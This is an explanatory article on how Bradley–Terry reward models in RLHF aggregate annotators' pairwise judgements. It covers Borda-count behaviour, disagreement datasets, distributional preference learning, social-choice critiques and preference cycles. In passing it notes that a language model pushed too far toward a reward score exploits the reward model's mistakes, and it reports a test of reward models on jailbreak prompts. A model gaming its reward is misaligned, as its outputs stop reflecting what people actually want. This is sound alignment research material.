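# Can Bradley–Terry reward models represent diverse human preferences?

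## How a Bradley–Terry reward model turns comparisons into scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to give any response a numerical score, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. The usual link between judgements and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking things from paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

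The usual reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, even though the same response can be good for one reader and poor for another. This involves two separate choices. The model uses a logistic formula to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred, and it uses the same scores for everyone who judged. Critics often blame the formula for effects that come from sharing the scores, so it helps to keep the two choices separate.

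### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of RLHF that became standard. To produce InstructGPT, the OpenAI team started with a language model they had already trained to imitate good answers, then went through three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.
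2. Fit a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of the next word.
3. Train the language model on those numbers. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because a model that chases the score too far ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

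The Bradley–Terry formula enters at the second step. Write $r(A)$ for the score of response A to some prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, since adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$ over the judged pairs. This loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and large when the order is wrong.

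For any three responses A, B and C, the model's win rates for A over B and B over C determine its win rate for A over C. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each score gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Gaps add, so A scores 1.69 above C, and the model must predict that A beats C about 84% of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can match all three rates.

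### What pooling hides

If many people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of judgements for A, so a 60/40 split gives a score gap of $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. That split can come from a population where every annotator picks A 60% of the time, or from one where 60% of annotators always choose A and 40% always choose B. The pooled data are the same in both cases, so the loss and the score gap are also the same.

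Asking everyone the same question twice would distinguish the two populations. In the mild population, only 52% of people would repeat their first answer ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), while in the divided one everybody would. A pooled dataset can't show this difference because it doesn't identify respondents or include repeat answers from the same person.

The third step of RLHF can amplify the majority's preference. Liu and colleagues write its objective as the expected score minus $\tau$ times the drift from the starting model, where $\tau$ sets how heavily drift counts. The model that maximizes this objective multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, then with $\tau = 1$ the trained model writes them in the ratio 3 to 2, matching the votes. With $\tau = 0.1$ the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so in the divided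 population the 40% who always want B would almost never get it.

So whether a reward model can "represent" diverse preferences depends on what the word is supposed to mean, and at least three readings are in play:

- It reproduces the pooled probabilities. If 60% of judgements favour A, the model predicts 60%.
- It ranks responses by some aggregate that one could defend to the people concerned, such as average utility, meaning how good a response is for each person, averaged over everyone.
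- It preserves who disagrees with whom, so that a developer could recover the 40% and what they wanted.

A shared score cannot preserve who disagrees with whom, because it depends only on the prompt and the response. This limit comes from using the same score for everyone, since a developer could add the annotator's identity as an input to $r$ without changing the logistic formula. Whether a shared score can preserve the pooled probabilities and the ranking depends on the data.

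### When pooled data fit the formula

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition under which the pooled probabilities do fit. Treat each judged pair as a winner and a loser. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winners come from one pool and the losers from another, and that knowing the winner reveals nothing about which loser came with it. Then the chance of seeing A beat B is $p_+(A)\,p_-(B)$, and the chance of seeing B beat A is $p_+(B)\,p_-(A)$. Divide one by the other:

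$$\frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(B)\,p_-(A)} = \frac{p_+(A)/p_-(A)}{p_+(B)/p_-(B)}$$

The odds split into a part that depends only on A and a part that depends only on B, which gives the Bradley–Terry model with the score $r(A) = \log\big(p_+(A)/p_-(A)\big)$. Conversely, any probabilities that fit the formula could have come from such a process, though the actual dataset may not have. Pukdee and colleagues think a dataset likely violates the condition if someone made each winning response by editing the losing one. They also concede that the condition is hard to test on data as complex as text.

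Notice that the condition doesn't mention agreement. Data on just two responses always fit, however bitter the split. Conversely, people with perfectly firm and consistent views can break the fit once someone pools them. Take 100 people who each hold one fixed ranking:

| Ranking, best to worst | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| C, A, B | 20 |
| B, C, A | 20 |
| A, C, B | 10 |
| B, A, C | 10 |

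Here 70 people prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer A to C, where the formula requires 84.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such a case, minimizing the loss gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted probabilities for these 100 people are roughly 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. The fit preserves the order of the three responses but makes A against C the most lopsided pair, when it was really the most evenly split. If annotators compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the same people yield about 56%, 56% and 61%, so the scores depend partly on how the pairs were chosen.

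More data does not remove the error that arises when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the formula and 6.6 points when they did not.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick good ones, so it need not predict probabilities accurately. If a system generates 500 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, applying any increasing function to the scores leaves the choice unchanged. They call correct ranking "order consistency" and show that the Bradley–Terry loss is only one way to achieve it. Across more than 12,000 runs, a classifier trained to predict whether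 a response had won its comparison, without seeing the other response, generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, although the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

This argument is a good defence against misfit, and it works for the 100 people above. It holds exactly for choosing the best of several candidates, but training with a drift penalty uses the size of the gaps as well as their order, as the 58-to-1 figure shows. A more serious limit is that Sun and colleagues assume one true utility exists and that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in it. Their annotators were existing reward models with noise added, so no two annotators in the experiments firmly held opposite preferences. Where 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, there is no true order to recover, only the majority's. Whether that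 order is a defensible aggregate depends on things a comparison doesn't record, such as how much each side cares. It also depends on which aggregate the scores follow, which is often something like the Borda count (a response's average chance of beating the alternatives).

Researchers had by then begun to study such assumptions in their own right. For *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, a workshop at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, the organisers called assumptions such as rational annotators and a homogeneous population "highly questionable" and invited economists, psychologists and social choice theorists to help examine them.

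### How much annotators disagree, and about what

Early RLHF papers contain some evidence on how far real annotators depart from one shared utility. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, each would split the labellers about 84/16. A separate group, who had labelled no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on four fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training labellers to 69.6% on the others, so the score carried over to new people, at least those hired through the same channels. They noted that the procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

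In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Yet the reward models' scores were well calibrated. When the gap between two responses' scores implied an 80% chance that a crowdworker would prefer one of them, crowdworkers chose it about 80% of the time. The predictions were especially accurate for a model trained only on helpfulness data. This suggests that a single score shared by everyone can reproduce pooled preference probabilities fairly well on average, even when people often disagree.

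Carefully recruited annotators still disagree. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, used only annotators who were native English speakers with degrees and had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Their average agreement was 67%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% by type of task.

An agreement rate gives no reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for them in two datasets that had several annotators per pair: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five each. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By that standard 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the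 causes, allowing more than one per pair. These were the commonest:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that some annotators missed or forgave | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals in different styles | 20% | 0% |
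| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Mistakes explain a minority of the disagreement. Most of the rest comes from matters on which reasonable people differ, many of them ordinary, such as whether a response should be 50 words long or 350.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset and tested whether a small score gap could identify pairs on which people would disagree. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The gaps were about as wide where annotators disagreed as where they agreed.

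For an evenly split pair, the formula's best score gap is zero, so the formula itself doesn't cause this overconfidence. Part of the cause is the common practice of reducing several judgements to a majority vote before training, which makes a 3–1 split look unanimous. But training on every individual judgement did no better overall, so majority voting can't be the only cause. The models seem not to have learned, from the text alone, which pairs would divide people. This also qualifies the calibration result at Anthropic, because scores can be right on average over thousands of pairs and still be overconfident on the contested ones. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports a finding that may help explain why. The small Bradley–Terry models trained for that study relied heavily on shortcuts such as a response's length, whether it complied with the request,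 and the recognisable style of the model that wrote it.

Two other datasets record who the annotators were. In the first, PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a 100-point scale. Many of the topics were controversial by design. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random, so most people would have preferred a different model whichever one a developer chose.

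PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so it rarely contains two people's judgments of the same responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset collected at Meta in which at least ten people judged the same set of responses for 2,582 prompts. In total, it has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

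The same work identifies a problem that arises before any formula is applied. In a survey of 15,000 people across the five countries, respondents chose among responses written to express different values, such as religious or secular comfort after a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. Yet when 21 leading language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all gave similarly secular and individualist responses by default. When developers draw candidate responses from such models, annotators seldom see options that would reveal their disagreement. Only 15% of ordinary four-response sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. In tests where a language model stood in for annotators with particular values, models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates beat the original model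 about as often as expected by chance, while those fine-tuned on the varied candidates won around 70–90% of the time. Giving each person a separate score would not have helped the models trained on ordinary candidates, because those comparisons did not capture the annotators' preferences about these values.

### Values or unstable answers?

All of this treats an annotator's answer as a preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that it always is. They compared repeated ratings from the same person, which is in effect the test that separates the mild population from the divided one. In PRISM they found 683 cases where one annotator had rated near-identical exchanges, and in 19.9% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different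 occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the figure was 35.7%, but four of the seven prompt pairs behind it differed in meaning, so some change in rating was correct. On the three equivalent pairs, about 29% of ratings moved by more than 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 large discrepancies on strictly identical PRISM items. They judged 25 to be answers with no real opinion behind them, 14 to be opinions formed on the spot, and 4 to be task failures, such as careless reading. Only one looked like a real but unsettled value. These proportions describe the unstable answers, not annotation in general. The instability also doesn't simply average out, because the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings, and removing them flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

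The evidence doesn't yet show how much of the disagreement is about values. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings on a sliding scale, and a person whose ratings vary by 20 points may still pick the same winner from a pair every time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred causes from the responses without going back to the annotators, so "length" in their table could mean a stable preference for short answers or a temporary one. The two findings are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Stable minority preferences are a reason for a developer to stop using one score for everyone, while annotators who would answer differently tomorrow are a reason to ask better questions. Distinguishing the two requires showing the same person the same comparison again, and RLHF datasets rarely include such repeats, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

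## What the shared score becomes when annotators disagree

When a developer fits one score per response to many people's judgements, the Bradley–Terry loss combines those judgements by a particular voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the data contain hidden context, meaning any information that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. In a pooled dataset, hidden context includes the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied and any momentary slip of attention. In the paper's notation, response A has a utility $u(A, z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, and an annotator picks the response with the higher utility given $z$.

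### The scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a response's average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally common pairs, and a model that can give each response any score at all. Where the loss is lowest, a tiny change to any one score leaves it unchanged. With the logistic formula, that condition becomes, for every response A,

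$$\sum_{B \neq A} \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \sum_{B \neq A} P(A \succ B)$$

The left side adds up A's predicted win rates against its rivals, and the right side adds up the actual ones. So the fitted model matches each response's average win rate, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. Counting each response as tied with itself adds one half to both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of a response's own score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

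Using one set of scores for all annotators means combining their preferences by some voting rule. That rule is the Borda count here because the formula is logistic. A different formula would generally weight the pairs in this sum differently.

The result is older than RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford. All of them assumed that the data came from a Bradley–Terry model, and the version for arbitrary preferences came later.

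Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count (average win rate) is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.7. C's is 0.2. B therefore receives the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. B's fitted score is 0.305 higher than A's, which predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% do. If a model were equally likely to produce A or B before training, training with a weak drift penalty ($\tau = 0.1$) would make it about 21 times as likely to produce B as A.

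B isn't obviously the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support, and cite the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

C's influence is harder to defend, because nobody ranks C first, yet A would lead without it. If a developer draws the responses to compare at random from a pool, B leads only when C makes up more than a fifth of that pool. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO's result depends on how developers sample the alternatives, even with infinite data.

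A can also regain first place if the developer replaces each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting, as is common. The scores then rank the responses by the number of majority contests each one wins, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A wins two, B one and C none.

### What comparisons leave out

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the rest, knowing about the grant may determine whether they can afford college.

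Suppose, for example, that including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average change is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so a developer maximising average utility would include the information. But the response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons, so it gets the lower score.

The Borda count also equals a response's average percentile across people, where each person's percentile is the share of responses they like less than that one. No one can therefore contribute more than 1, however much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't regard this limit as simply a defect, because a system that follows the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

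They show that the scores rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from each response's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. Random errors of judgement might meet this condition, but stable tastes usually won't, since a person who dislikes one long answer tends to dislike others. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet it, because the deviations are −2.2 and +8.8 for including the information and zero for leaving it out, which has the same utility for everyone.

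The shared score can fail to rank responses by average utility even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. In the three-response example, suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The average utilities are 6, 1 and 0.2, which is the same order as the majority votes, but B still gets the top score.

A better fitting method cannot remove the problem in general, because votes do not record how much each person gains or loses. If low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, the average value of the Pell Grant information would be −0.4, but everyone would vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that turns anonymous comparisons into one score per response will misrank some responses by average utility for some population.

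### Asking the same person again

Collecting more judgements from each person can help. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each judgement with another by the same user allows an approximate correction to DPO. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person must repeat a comparison on the same task before one can rank options by average utility.

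Their method relies on people being inconsistent. They assume each person follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, so someone with a strong preference picks the same option nearly every time, while someone with a weak one often switches. Even then, one answer per person isn't enough. If users in the Pell Grant case answered this way, with the utilities above as score gaps, the information would still win only about 42% of comparisons. Repeated answers show how often each person picks each option, and the size of that person's score gap can be calculated from that.

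The number of repeats needed grows as $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that one needs to detect. Estimating each person's utilities and averaging them can need about $1/\Delta^2$ repeats, because the estimates are biased. Better methods reach the logarithmic rate, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. Their proof constructs two populations that produce the same pattern of answers over a given number of repeats but have opposite average preferences. One of their methods chooses the number of repeats at random, and in simulations with five options it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 repeats per person and task.

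That takes surprisingly little data, though it rests on strong assumptions. The analyst must know how noisy people's choices are and the range of their possible utilities, and each repeat must be independent of the last. Someone who remembers their first answer and sticks to it would look like someone with an intense preference. And if people always choose what they prefer, as in the original Pell Grant case, the analyst learns nothing about intensity by repeating the question. The data are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

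### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which is meant to detect where hidden context matters and needs no extra data.

1. For each response, the model outputs a distribution of possible utilities. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(A)$ and standard deviation $s(A)$. In the other, called categorical, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced utility values.
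2. To predict a comparison, one imagines drawing a utility for each response and asks how often A's is higher. With normal distributions, the answer is $\Phi\big((\mu(A) - \mu(B))/\sqrt{s(A)^2 + s(B)^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Training minimises the average of $-\log$ of this probability, with the winner of each comparison in the place of A.

A summary measure, $r^2$, gives the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between responses:

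$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(A)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(A)] + \mathrm{E}[s(A)^2]}$$

A low value suggests that hidden context has a large effect.

In the three-response example, the additional output lets the model give B and C very narrow distributions, with B just above C, and give A a wide one with the highest mean, about a quarter of A's standard deviation above the other two. The predictions can then get arbitrarily close to the real rates of 60%, 60% and 100%, which no set of single scores can match.

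Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. When a model is trained on both halves, the training data doesn't include which criterion applied, so the criterion is hidden context. The test used "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt was paired with one safe and one harmful response. The cautious versions of DPL scored a response by its 0.01 quantile, the utility it has only a 1% chance of falling below.

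| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

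The improvement came from scoring responses cautiously, by a lower quantile of the distribution. When DPL used the mean instead, it did worse than the standard model on the jailbreak prompts. The distributions were still necessary, since a single score has no lower quantile. As expected, $r^2$ was lowest on the combined data. For normal DPL it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two together. For categorical DPL the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so $r^2$ values are mainly useful for comparisons within the same version of DPL.

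This evidence comes from two conflicting labelling criteria and may not apply to disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them. A cautious score such as the 0.01 quantile is suitable when one of the two criteria is safety. When people simply want different things, it penalises the responses they disagree about. In the three-response example, it ranks A last, below even C, although 60% of people like A best.

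A deeper problem is that the second step draws the two utilities independently, even though one person judges both responses. Suppose everyone values A equally, and people differ only in how much they like B and C, which they like or dislike together. The votes could be the same as before. DPL would still attribute the disagreement to A, because it can reproduce the unanimous preference for B over C only by making both their distributions narrow. DPL also cannot distinguish people who waver from people who firmly disagree.

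### Choosing the voting rule openly

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences, offers another response. If fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote, developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, make this case with an example of 23 voters and three options. Given the same ballots, the Borda count elects C, instant-runoff voting elects A, and ranked pairs elects B. They propose adding an explicit step to RLHF in which several people rank the same responses and a chosen rule combines the rankings before anyone fits a reward model.

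They are cautious about the Borda count partly because it "badly violates independence of clones". Clones are options that every voter ranks together, with no other option between them, and a good rule shouldn't let an extra clone change which of the other options wins. Language models produce many near-duplicates, such as paraphrases of one answer. In the three-response example, C always ranks directly below B, so it could be a clumsier paraphrase of B, and adding it moves first place from A to B.

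Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight in the loss to responses that have close neighbours. They prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores, as long as small changes to a response cause only small changes in how people vote. The guarantee doesn't apply if everyone notices that the paraphrase is worse. Giving A half the weight and B and C a quarter each would still leave B ahead, by 0.575 to 0.55. Someone also has to decide which responses count as close.

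The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as both papers point out. If the 60% who favour A claimed to rank B last, B's Borda count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win. Switching to another voting rule wouldn't eliminate this problem, since every reasonable one sometimes rewards insincere votes.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

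When each response can have any score, the Borda theorem at least guarantees that a response everyone prefers to another will score higher. This guarantee can fail for real reward models, which must score responses outside their training data and so compute scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

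Their counterexample can be shown with three responses, A, B and C, whose two features have values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Of the annotators, 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry scores rise in equal steps from C to B to A, just as the first feature does, so the fitted model puts all its weight on that feature. Each response then gets a near-copy. The copy of C has slightly less of the first feature, and its second feature is higher by half that amount. Everyone prefers this copy to C, because the 60% value the second feature three times as much as the first, while the 40% dislike the first and are indifferent to the second. The fitted model still scores the copy lower, because comparisons between a response and its near-copy involve such small differences in features that they hardly affect the weights.

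Ge and colleagues prove the same result for a broad class of convex losses, so the logistic formula isn't the cause. Using majority labels doesn't solve the problem either, because any linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can reverse a unanimous preference. However, Ge and colleagues construct a rule that respects both unanimity and majorities by choosing among the rankings that a linear model can produce.

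They stress that their results are theoretical, and developers usually train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer classes of model. Better data might help, since *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that linear models respect unanimity in an idealised setting where comparisons point evenly in all directions and involve equally large differences.

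Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as if they were the same, and it shrinks as the model's features become more detailed. The other comes from disagreement that no single score can fit, and more detailed features expose more of this disagreement. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

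### Does standard practice escape?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point to data collection to explain why RLHF succeeds in practice despite breaking so many rules of good voting. To save money, developers usually have only one person judge each pair. Every observed win rate is then 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda count is the share of rivals it beats. Xiao and colleagues prove that if every pair has exactly one judgment, a response that beats all others in the data gets the highest score.

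The theorem still holds, but the "majority" for each pair is one annotator's judgement. Suppose a different random person judges each of the three pairs in the earlier example. A, the population's favourite, beats both rivals and scores highest in only 36% of such datasets, while B does so in 40%. In the remaining 24%, the three results form a cycle and the scores tie. If one person ranks all the responses, as InstructGPT's labellers did, the scores reproduce that person's ranking.

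A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If similar pairs recur across thousands of prompts, with a new annotator each time, responses like A will beat responses like B about 60% of the time. The model must fit those shares with related scores, which restores the conditions of the Borda theorem. Xiao and colleagues call the rescue "largely incidental" and warn that it may disappear once developers collect several judgements per pair.

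They recommend majority labels for that case, and prove that these respect both majorities and unanimity if annotators rank all the responses and each response can have any score. Ge and colleagues' result shows that the second condition matters. Majority labels also don't record how large the minority was.

Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, under which a language model should produce each response about as often as people rank it first. In the three-response example, the model should produce A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never. Converting the fitted Bradley–Terry scores directly into probabilities instead gives 38% for A, 51% for B and 11% for C.

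## Cyclic preferences and training without a score

The populations considered so far all had a majority order, even where the fitted scores did not reproduce it, but some populations have none. One example is a population of three equal groups. The first ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a cycle. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century mathematician who formalised it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the idea back to Ramon Llull's 13th-century writings on church elections.

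Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of one half. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives them the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Replacing the logistic formula with another curve wouldn't help, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

If the three responses have equal scores, RLHF doesn't change the starting model's odds among them. But if the first group has 34% of the people and the others have 33% each, A gets the highest score, by about 0.013. With no drift penalty, the trained model would then always produce A, even though 66% of people prefer C to A.

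### Cycles in one person

One person can have cyclic preferences too. A reader might pick the more accurate of two responses when their lengths are similar, but the shorter one when their lengths are very different. Given responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, each more accurate than the last, this reader may prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. No personal score could represent this reader's preferences, unlike those of the people in the three groups. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in 1969 (noted in Toyoda, 2026, *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*).

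To tell the two kinds of cycle apart, a researcher needs to know who made each judgment, and the same person must judge all three pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses in a list, so no labeller's ranking could contain a cycle. Chatbot Arena votes don't help either, since *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the data don't identify voters.

### How common are cycles?

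The best evidence would be a count of cycles among responses to the same prompt, with many people judging every pair. Little human data of this kind exists. The main tests instead use Arena data, where the items are language models and each win rate pools votes over many prompts and users.

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, counted 393 three-way cycles among 57 Arena models, or about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible triples. If a coin toss had decided each pair, about 25% of triples would form cycles. In a smaller dataset with 11 models and about 50 comparisons per pair, 19 of the 165 possible triples formed cycles. Some of these cycles may be noise, since a few votes can reverse the apparent winner when two models are close.

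Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether noise could explain the misfit in another Arena dataset, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The method converts each win rate into the score gap it implies, then splits these gaps into a part that some set of scores could produce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total variation. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right, noise alone produced a remainder of 2.5% on average, and the probability of a remainder of at least 4.2% was 0.008.

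The Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit these data exactly, but the misfit is small. The model loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, compared with 0.082 bits in the three-group example. No individual cycle stood out, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. The cyclic remainder includes any failure of the gaps to add up, not just majority cycles, so the 100 people in the first section would produce a remainder despite their clear majority order.

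A larger study suggests that much of the misfit comes from comparisons between closely related models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the stronger of two closely related models wins more often than their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is possibly because near-copies share most of their quirks, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. The pattern violates the Bradley–Terry formula but doesn't create a cycle, because the stronger model still wins most of the votes.

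Bakshi and colleagues also tested a general preference model, which can represent cycles, on held-out votes. It and the other flexible models they tested improved predictions by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of Arena models absent from the training data. If large, stable cycles were common among Arena models, one would expect a bigger gain.

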